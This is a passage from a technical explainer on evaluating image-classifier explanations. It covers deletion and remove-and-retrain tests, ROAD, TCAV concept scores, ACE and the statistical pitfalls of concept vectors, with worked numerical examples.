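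The balloon illustrates why Sundararajan and colleagues had avoided deletion tests. The network may be reacting to the strangeness of the damaged image. To measure this effect, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognize the objects was still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

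The choice of replacement can also hide differences between methods. When Poolpol and colleagues blacked out patches of breast scans, the deletion scores of six methods ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, while a random order scored 0.355. The black they used was far darker than anything in the test scans. When they instead made the network, a transformer, ignore the patches altogether, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six methods changed with the replacement value.

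A network's answer can also be changed without using any evidence from the image. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), an unconstrained optimizer that started from an all-black image made a ResNet-50 give the target category in 97.1% of cases. A map tuned to produce large changes in the score may likewise exploit the network's quirks.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the strange images by training new networks on them. They called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

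1. Train a network and make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from random starting weights on the altered training images. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
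5. Run the same procedure on pixels chosen at random and on pixels ranked by a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

A good map should reduce accuracy more than either control, since neither control uses the network.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing these features reduced accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

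The main experiment used ResNet-50 networks and the image datasets ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels in 18 ways, made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks. Half of the altered datasets were for a companion test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The table gives the accuracy after removing the highest-ranked 90% of pixels, so a lower number means a better ranking.

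| Pixels removed | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The last three rows combine gradient maps of 15 noisy copies of each image. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion, and plain SmoothGrad did worse still. The results on ImageNet were similar, with accuracy of 63.53% for random deletion, 66.75% for gradients, 11.09% for squared SmoothGrad and 10.41% for VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues report that the three basic methods did worse than random deletion at every level, but their figures include exceptions. For example, with 10%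 of the pixels removed from Birdsnap images, accuracy was 58.47% for guided backpropagation and 60.11% for random deletion.

The three SmoothGrad variants differ in how they combine the noisy maps. Plain SmoothGrad takes the mean, ḡ, of a pixel's derivatives gₖ over the n copies. The other two use squares:

squared SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σₖ gₖ²

VarGrad = (1/n) Σₖ (gₖ − ḡ)²

Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 3, −3, 2 and −2 in four noisy copies of an image, and another has 1 in all four. SmoothGrad gives them scores of 0 and 1, squared SmoothGrad 6.5 and 1, and VarGrad 6.5 and 0. SmoothGrad therefore ranks the second pixel higher, while the other two rank the first higher. In real images the mean derivative is often close to zero, which makes squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad nearly the same. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, but could not explain why the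 two methods did so well.

### Negative pixels stay in the picture

On Birdsnap, networks retrained without the 90% of each image's pixels that plain SmoothGrad scored highest lost an oddly small 1.63 percentage points of accuracy. The remaining pixels had the lowest scores, but these scores are signed, so the lowest are the most negative, and a strongly negative pixel can matter a lot.

Hooker and colleagues checked this by squaring the basic methods' scores before ranking the pixels, which removes the signs. All three methods then did slightly better than random deletion. The well-known finding that popular methods are no better than random therefore applies to their signed rankings. Squaring alone brought only small gains, so averaging must account for most of the lead of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

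Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the signs of the attributions distort ROAR. A pointed ear might count against "cat" because it is even better evidence for "lynx". ROAR then leaves the ear in the picture, and the retrained network can use it to recognize the cat. In their example with integrated gradients and 90% of the pixels removed, ranking pixels by the size of their attributions and ignoring sign brought accuracy 6% below that of random deletion.

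The companion test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels, ranks the methods very differently. When Hooker and colleagues kept only 10% of each Birdsnap image, accuracy was 62.64% with integrated gradients, 55.32% with squared SmoothGrad and 37.24% with random pixels. Higher accuracy is better in this test, so integrated gradients did 25 points better than random selection, after doing 22 points worse in the removal test. Hooker and colleagues thought the companion test less useful because most methods had similar scores. Cai and colleagues prefer it because it only tests whether a map finds useful pixels, while ROAR tests whether the map finds all of them. A network may not have learned to use some of the useful pixels, and a faithful map should leave those out.

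### The shape of the deleted region

Retraining creates its own problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of deleted pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and deleting it leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly.

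Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with real maps. They trained a network only on the masks that show which pixels to delete from the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

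Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If some neighbours are missing too, the computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn the formula.

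Rong and colleagues compared eight methods by deleting either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. When a constant colour replaced the deleted pixels and the model was retrained, the rank correlation between the two rankings of the methods was −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. The filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, it raised the rank correlation between results with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining. It took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

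ROAD also ranked the methods differently. Among the variants of integrated gradients, plain SmoothGrad came first and VarGrad last, the reverse of what Hooker and colleagues had found. This makes it hard to recommend squared SmoothGrad or VarGrad based on ROAR alone.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD's method of filling in deleted pixels works only for images. Cai and colleagues object that many maps compare the image with a particular baseline, so a test that fills in the pixels with other values may not measure what the map describes.

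### An advantage for blurry maps

Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues did not test, has done well in later ROAR experiments. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, suggest that its coarse maps cover whole features, while fine-grained maps leave gaps through which the retrained network can still recognize the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found that deleting pixels according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation had no effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy until 70% were gone. Their own method did better than both but slightly worse than Grad-CAM. With smoothed maps, it matched Grad-CAM.

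Song, Cha and Seo studied this advantage directly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026, first posted in 2023). They deleted half of each image in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 70.99% when they deleted random pixels and 28.15% when they deleted one random rectangle. When they deleted 90% of each image, the figures were 61.95% and 5.33%. A random rectangle contains no information about any network, yet it did better than squared SmoothGrad had done on Birdsnap. The comparison is rough because the collections and training differ, but it suggests that much of squared SmoothGrad's lead over random pixels could come from removing connected regions.

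They also blurred the maps from nine sources, including a random one and an edge filter, and ran ROAR again. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. With ROAD, it helped in 78 of 81. Yet blurring can't add information about the network. If A is the map, Ã the blurred map, X the image and Z the network and explanation method, then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

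where I measures how much one thing reveals about another once the image is known. This is the data processing inequality. A better ROAR result is therefore not enough to show that a map reveals more about the network.

The proof includes an example with two pixels, each on or off at random, and a label that always equals the first pixel. The original map marks either the first or the second pixel, depending on the network or the method. A program that always marks the first pixel gets a better ROAR result, because deleting that pixel reduces accuracy to 50%, but its map is the same for every network.

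### When to use the test

This example relates to an older objection that the retrained network is not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls further than it does with random deletion, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. The random rectangles weaken that reply, because deleting them also lowers accuracy more than deleting random pixels does. The comparison would be more convincing if the random regions matched the map's regions in size and smoothness.

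If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is even harder to interpret. When a bird's beak and feet each identify the species, deleting the beak may not lower accuracy, even if the original network relied on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing several levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

The method also requires so much retraining that Khakzar and colleagues left out ImageNet. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels and retraining only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is 100 times faster than retraining in full. It also leaves most of the original network in place, which partly answers the objection that retraining tests a different network.

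Researchers still use all of these tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAR on CIFAR-10 to support a new method. Removing half the pixels using that method's maps reduced accuracy to about 30%. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses ROAD and notes that it reduces some distortions but doesn't remove them all. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends either insertion and deletion or ROAR for checking maps made with RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar images. That is fair, but ROAR still needs controls for the maps' signs and blurriness. Song and colleagues advise reporting how smooth each map is alongside its result.

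ROAR is most useful for choosing between methods for a type of data, when the researcher can train many networks. If a method clearly beats random regions of similar shape, it finds pixels that help identify the categories in that dataset and that other pixels can't easily replace. This doesn't show that any single map is right, or that a particular network used those pixels. An engineer with one finished network can more suitably use the auditor's check, which covers the marked region and then random ones. Preferably, the check uses several kinds of filling and random regions that match the marked one in both shape and size.

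## Building a concept activation vector and computing a TCAV score

Covering part of a photograph can show that a region mattered to a network, but not which of its features mattered. If the score for "zebra" falls when someone covers the animal's flank, the network may have been using the stripes, the contrast between black and white or the outline of the body. The result also applies only to that photograph, while an engineer may want to know whether stripes affect the "zebra" score in general.

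Kim and colleagues propose TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which tests how sensitive a classifier is to a concept the user chooses. The user defines the concept, for example "striped", by supplying pictures of it. For the category "zebra", the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs whose "zebra" logit would rise if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. The method works on a trained network and doesn't require the training images to be labelled for stripes.

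### From example pictures to a direction

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in the activations of one layer. The user finds it as follows.

1. Collect pictures of the concept. They don't have to come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine in one case, while Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a popular software library, uses 120 for each pattern.
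2. Collect a set of random pictures.
3. Run both sets through the network and record the chosen layer's activations. In a convolutional layer, the values at all positions form one long list, which has 100,352 numbers for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.
4. Fit a linear classifier that tells the concept pictures' activations from the random ones. It divides the space of activations with a flat boundary.
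5. Take the vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV.

When a layer's activations for each picture contain far more numbers than there are pictures, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on pictures it was not fitted to, which is how Kim and colleagues measured it. Their classifiers for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for people and objects were more accurate in higher layers. Low accuracy suggests that the layer doesn't represent the concept, or at least not as a single direction.

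In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) compute the CAV from mean activations instead of training a linear classifier. The vector points from the mean of all the pictures to the mean of the concept pictures. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with means of (4, 5) for the striped pictures and (1, 1) for an equal number of random pictures. The overall mean is (2.5, 3), so the vector is (1.5, 2). Dividing by its length, 2.5, gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8).

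This was on average 46 times faster than fitting a classifier. On Inception v3, it took 0.4 seconds per vector instead of 44.7. The two kinds of vector usually pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 for each network. However, the proof that they agree needs strong assumptions about how the activations are distributed. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 pictures per concept, twice as many as in the smallest of the original experiments.

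### From a direction to a score

A network can represent stripes without using them to recognize zebras. To find out whether it uses them, TCAV measures how the logit responds to a small step along the CAV:

S(x) = lim (h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))) / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v, as ε approaches 0

Here f(x) is the layer's activation for image x, h is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the logit, and v is the CAV. S(x) is the sensitivity of the logit to the concept. Like a gradient map it comes from a derivative, but one taken with respect to the activations and in a single direction. The score for the category is then

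TCAV score = (number of the category's images with S(x) > 0) / (number of the category's images)

The table works this out for four zebra photographs and the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.7 |
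| D | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that a step towards stripes would raise the logit for almost every zebra, and a score near 0 means that it would do so for almost none. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

The score ignores the size of the sensitivities. Photograph B would count the same if its sensitivity were −20, and a concept that raises every logit by a trivial amount gets a perfect 1. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes size into account. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, do this by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve:

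α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α × S(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets how steeply it rises. The four zebras score 0.67 if α is 1 and 0.79 if α is 5, and the score approaches the original 0.75 as α grows further. The smooth version is meant for sensitivities near zero, whose signs can flip when the random pictures change. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that these flips can make the ordinary score differ widely from one run to the next.

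Any set of pictures produces a vector, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n the number of runs. They discard CAVs that fail this t-test. If 500 runs have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 28, far beyond any usual threshold. But a mean of 0.53 gives a t of 3.4, which is also significant, so a concept can pass even if its effect is barely more consistent than a coin flip. The user needs to look at the mean as well as the test.

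The test removed at least one misleading result. In one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its CAV was not significant. In the layers whose CAVs passed the test, "striped" was always the most important pattern.

### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. For example, the vectors for brown hair and black hair both point partly towards hair in general. Likewise, a high score for "striped" might mean only that the network responds to patterns of any kind.

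To separate related concepts, Kim and colleagues replace the random pictures with pictures of the alternatives. For a relative CAV for "striped", the linear classifier is trained to distinguish striped pictures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. Suppose the first number in the two-number layer is high for all patterns, so that the mean activation is (4, 5) for striped pictures and (4, 2) for the mixture. The difference between the means is (0, 3), which gives a relative CAV of (0, 1), where the first number has no weight.

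With this vector, the four zebras have sensitivities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The score is 0.75 again, but photograph B now counts and photograph A doesn't, because A's logit depended only on the number that all patterns share. A relative score also depends on the alternatives used for comparison. A low score for "striped" against "meshed" could mean that both matter equally, so it isn't evidence that the network ignores stripes.

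### What the scores showed about two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception v3, mostly with relative CAVs. They tested the concepts of colour, texture, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the networks' categories. Some results matched common sense, such as red being important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

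Of the concepts tested for "dumbbell", "arms" was the most important. Other researchers had already used a network to generate a picture of a dumbbell, and the picture included an arm holding it. TCAV measured this association using only 30 pictures per concept.

Some results suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and one particular race was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", which confirmed an earlier finding. Race had more influence in layers closer to the output, while stripes already affected "zebra" in earlier layers. Sundar Pichai used a similar example in *At I/O '19* (2019), when he presented TCAV at Google's developer conference and announced that its code was freely available. He wrote that TCAV could reveal that a model for recognizing doctors treated being male as important because its training data had more pictures of male doctors. Such a result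 would still need checking, since the example pictures of men may have something else in common, such as their clothes.

To check that the vectors stood for the intended concepts, Kim and colleagues first sorted new pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO example pictures. When they sorted neckties by "model women", the top three all showed women. Sorting can therefore also reveal unintended patterns in the examples a user chose.

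They then started from a random image and repeatedly altered it to increase its activation in the direction of a CAV. The CAVs for knitted fabric, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that resembled those concepts. People judged the results of both checks by eye, as they had once judged saliency maps. Neither check shows whether a logit depends on the concept.

The evidence is better from networks where the researchers knew more about what the network relied on. TCAV had the highest model contrast in BAM. In networks that Kim and colleagues trained on captioned photographs, its scores closely followed whether the network relied on the picture or the caption.

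Kim and colleagues also tested images that a network had wrongly classified as zebras with near certainty. One set was essentially random noise, and the other was ordinary photographs with imperceptible changes. The distributions of TCAV scores differed from those for real zebras, so an unusual set of scores might be a sign of tampering. They acknowledge that this may not be enough for a defence.

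### A doctor disagrees with the model

In the medical test, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors assign these grades by looking for specific signs, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts.

For grade 4, where the network was accurate, the signs that doctors associate with that grade had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as they should, but so did a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give the grade 2 type of aneurysm less importance for grade 1.

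The score doesn't fully explain the mistakes, though. It shows that a step towards the grade 2 sign raises the logit for grade 1, which by itself would make the network choose grade 1 more often. To explain why the network chose grade 2 instead, one would have to show that the logit for grade 2 rises even more, which a count of positive sensitivities can't do. The result is a good reason to investigate how the network separates the two grades, but it doesn't show how to correct the network.

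TCAV also has no way to carry out the doctor's request, because it only measures a finished network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a network that does. It first predicts a set of concepts from the image and then predicts the label from those concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the image x into concepts and f turns the concepts into the label ŷ. If the network wrongly reports a bone spur on a knee X-ray, a radiologist can correct that entry and see the new grade for arthritis. Correcting such mistakes substantially improved accuracy in simulations.

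On knee X-rays with ten concepts, the best bottleneck networks had a slightly smaller typical error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale). On 200 bird species with 112 concepts, the best bottleneck network got 19.9% of its answers wrong, slightly more than the ordinary network's 17.5%. The disadvantage of bottleneck networks is that someone has to label the training images for every concept.

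Koh and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read the concepts from an ordinary network, much as one would to build a CAV. The classifiers got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, while the bottleneck networks got 3.1% to 3.4% wrong. An ordinary network may therefore not represent the user's concepts clearly enough for a CAV to capture them.

### Finding concepts automatically

Users can test only the concepts they think of. They won't collect pictures of shirts, for example, unless they suspect that the network recognizes basketball by the players' shirts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automated the search for concepts with a method called ACE, which Ghorbani worked on as an intern at Google Brain. For each category, ACE works as follows.

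1. Take 50 training images and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar colour. The large segments tend to contain whole objects and the small ones textures. This gives 7,250 segments.
2. Resize every segment to the network's usual input size and record its activation in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations. Keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that are very small or come from only a few images.
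4. Treat each remaining cluster as the example pictures for a concept, and compute its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception v3 for 100 ImageNet categories. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important and the asphalt under it was not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48. The network had learned a spurious correlation, which ACE revealed without anyone choosing jerseys as a concept to test.

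To test whether the clusters made sense to people, they asked 30 participants to pick the odd one out of six images. Participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. The participants agreed less on what the clusters meant. On average, 56% described a cluster with the most common word or a synonym.

The researchers also tested whether the network could classify an image from its concepts alone. They pasted segments from a category's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the categories, and more than 40% for over half of the categories. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time (the paper prints 0.001%). Randomly placed patches of zebra skin were enough for the network to predict "zebra", which suggests that it needs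 little information about the animal's shape. These results are strong evidence that the concepts can be sufficient for classification, but they don't show that the network relies on all of them in an ordinary photograph.

ACE can only find concepts that fit inside a segment, so it could discover a jersey but probably not an abstract idea. It sometimes splits one concept into several. For example, it put wavy, calm and shiny sea into three clusters with similarly high scores. It also groups segments by the network's own activations, so segments in the same cluster may look unrelated to a person. Ghorbani and colleagues saw a few incoherent clusters, though never among a category's five most important concepts.

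Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated part of this work with their faster vectors. Stripes were still the leading concept for "lionfish", with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the original kind of CAV. *ConEx* (2026) also finds concepts automatically and calculates CAVs from averages, but uses them to make saliency maps that show where each concept appears, which a TCAV score does not show.

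### Uses in 2025 and 2026

TCAV is a natural fit for medicine because doctors already describe images in terms of named signs. However, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes its use in pathology as largely confined to research. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, suggests that the need to supply sets of examples may have kept such methods from spreading in medical imaging.

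In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They used nine concepts that cardiologists associate with heart failure. The highest reported score was 0.984, for a delay in the electrical signal called left bundle branch block. They took such results as evidence that the model agrees with medical knowledge. But apart from a random control, they tested only concepts they expected to matter, so the scores couldn't have revealed that the model relied on an unwanted cue.

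Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, studied a network that sorted images from inside the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. They tested it for polyps (growths) and for medical instruments, which should not matter. For each concept, they made 20 pairs of example sets with 45 images per set. They put the other concept in 20 images of every set so that it couldn't influence the CAV.

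The concept "polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones in all 20 runs. The result for "instrument" was not significant. But when the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly. Instruments evidently made the network more likely to predict "normal", an effect the TCAV test did not detect. Pasting can also leave visible traces that affect a network, but a separate method that examines single channels also linked instruments to the normal class. A concept that fails the significance test may still affect the network's predictions.

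Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, measured how often TCAV finds a concept it should find. They paired skin images that differed strongly in one feature, such as pigmentation, but hardly at all in six others, and trained networks to tell the two groups apart. The feature that differed should get the highest TCAV score, and it reliably did in 11 of 16 networks. A method that changed one feature at a time in computer-generated images identified the correct feature in all 16.

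TCAV succeeded on 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 networks and on none of the four transformers. The software also affected the results. With the default settings of Captum, the library that Lee and colleagues had used, TCAV failed on all three networks that Rahman and colleagues tried, and nearly 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1.

Researchers also use concept vectors without the TCAV score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses them to represent an unwanted cue and try to stop a network from relying on it. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) applies related classifiers to a forecasting network to identify the mechanisms behind rainfall.

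According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers often find a language model's direction for a concept such as honesty by taking the mean activations for one set of prompts and subtracting the mean for a contrasting set. Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, changes the model's behaviour. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested whether steering directions can also detect a concept in the model's activations. Some could, but directions from two common fine-tuning methods did only slightly better than random ones.

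## Checking that a concept score means what it says

A TCAV score depends on the network, but also on the layer, the pictures that illustrate the concept and the pictures they are compared with. A concept can get a high, statistically significant score even if the network doesn't use it.

### Meaningless concepts that pass the test

Kim and colleagues use new random pictures in every run of their t-test but keep the same concept pictures, so the test can't detect a chance peculiarity in the concept pictures.

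Suppose the "zebra" logit depends on only one of a layer's activations, which has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 over all photographs. Thirty pictures with nothing in common might average 5.2 by chance, since the standard error of their average is 0.18. The user compares them with 500 random sets of 300 pictures, whose averages nearly all fall between 4.9 and 5.1. If the CAV is the difference between the means, it points towards a higher activation in almost every run, and the score in those runs is 1. The t-test then gives a highly significant result, even though the thirty pictures share no concept.

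One remedy is to resample the concept pictures as well as the random ones. Another is to replace the concept pictures with many random sets, one at a time, and count how many get a score at least as extreme as the concept's. In this example, nearly all the random sets would score 0 or 1, so a score of 1 for "striped" would be unremarkable. This comparison is especially important with software settings that produce mostly scores of 0 or 1, like those Rahman and colleagues tried.

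*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares each score with the mean score of CAVs made from random pictures, using the same layer, instead of with 0.5. That mean can fall below 0.5 because a sensitivity of exactly zero doesn't count as positive. If 20 of 100 zebra photographs have zero sensitivity in every direction, random CAVs average 0.4.

Significance also depends on how many runs the user chooses. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean score of 0.53 is significant after 500 runs but not after 20, when t is only 0.67. More runs can't correct for a hidden cue in the concept pictures, such as the suits in pictures of CEOs, because the cue is present in every run.

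### Why more pictures may not steady the score

The choice of random pictures also introduces chance variation. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* keeps the concept pictures fixed and proves that, under mild conditions, a CAV's variance (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Experiments with images, text, tables and combinations of images and text confirmed this, but the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off.

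This is because the score depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity. We assume that one photograph's measured sensitivity varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 2/√N. The table shows how often the measured sensitivity is positive, and the variance of the resulting vote, which is 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Random pictures | Standard deviation | True sensitivity 0.1: positive | Variance of vote | True sensitivity 0: positive | Variance of vote |
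|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.21 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 84% | 0.13 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | 50% | 0.25 |

The sensitivities of neutral photographs can also change sign together, because they share one CAV. Suppose that of 100 zebra photographs, 60 have clearly positive sensitivities, 20 clearly negative and 20 neutral. If the neutral ones have similar gradients, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 however many random pictures the user collects.

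The variance levels off permanently only if some sensitivities are exactly zero. The sign of a sensitivity of 0.01 would settle eventually, but it would take about 160,000 pictures for 98% of runs to agree on it. The experiments used 10 to 300 random pictures per run, too few to tell whether the variance had levelled off permanently or was still falling slowly. On bird photographs, Schnoor and colleagues found that the variance kept falling up to 400 pictures, although more slowly than 1/N.

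*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends averaging the scores from several runs of modest size, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. A single run with all the pictures is better for getting a stable direction, for example to steer a model.

### Replacing the step with a curve

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with splitting up the pictures to get a stable score. Each CAV then comes from fewer pictures and is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. With α-TCAV, they instead use all the pictures for one CAV, and the smooth curve Φ(αS) gives a sensitivity S near zero about half a vote. They derive two values for α:

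to match the average of s runs: α = √(N/(s − 1)) / σ

to give a probability: α = √N / σ

N is the total number of example pictures, and σ/√N is the standard deviation of the measured sensitivity. With the second value, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the measured sensitivity and no prior reason to expect either sign. The next table applies these formulas to one photograph, with 400 example pictures and σ = 2.

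| Method | True sensitivity 0.1: mean vote | Variance | True sensitivity 0: variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, votes of 0 or 1 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Average of four CAVs, 100 pictures each | 0.69 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| α-TCAV, α = 5.8 | 0.69 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| α-TCAV, α = 10 | 0.76 | 0.056 | 0.083 |

The noise differs between photographs, so for a whole class they first divide each sensitivity by its estimated standard deviation. They tested the method on ten attributes and ten species of bird, drawing 250 new CAVs for each setting. The first kind of α closely reproduced the average of five runs, with less variance. Smoothing hardly changed the order of the concepts, so its main benefit is a more repeatable number.

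The probability version still doesn't measure the size of an effect. Its α grows with √N, so with enough pictures even a trivial positive sensitivity gets a vote close to 1. Smoothing also can't correct a CAV that points the wrong way. Some attributes are more common in certain species, and a CAV for such an attribute may partly represent the species. When Schnoor and colleagues gave each species equal weight in their reference CAV, the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity sometimes changed considerably.

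### Layers, overlapping concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on a network. This would require

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every image, where f turns the first layer's activations a into the later layer's, and v₁ and v₂ are the CAVs. A single ReLU shows the difficulty. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single v₂ fits both. They prove that the equation can hold only if f is a linear function plus one that repeats exactly along v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

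Concept scores from different layers of a network can contradict one another. Some tests used Elements, a set of computer-drawn shapes with known colours, textures and positions. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, scores from a late layer suggested that stripes count towards "tiger", while scores from earlier layers suggested no effect.

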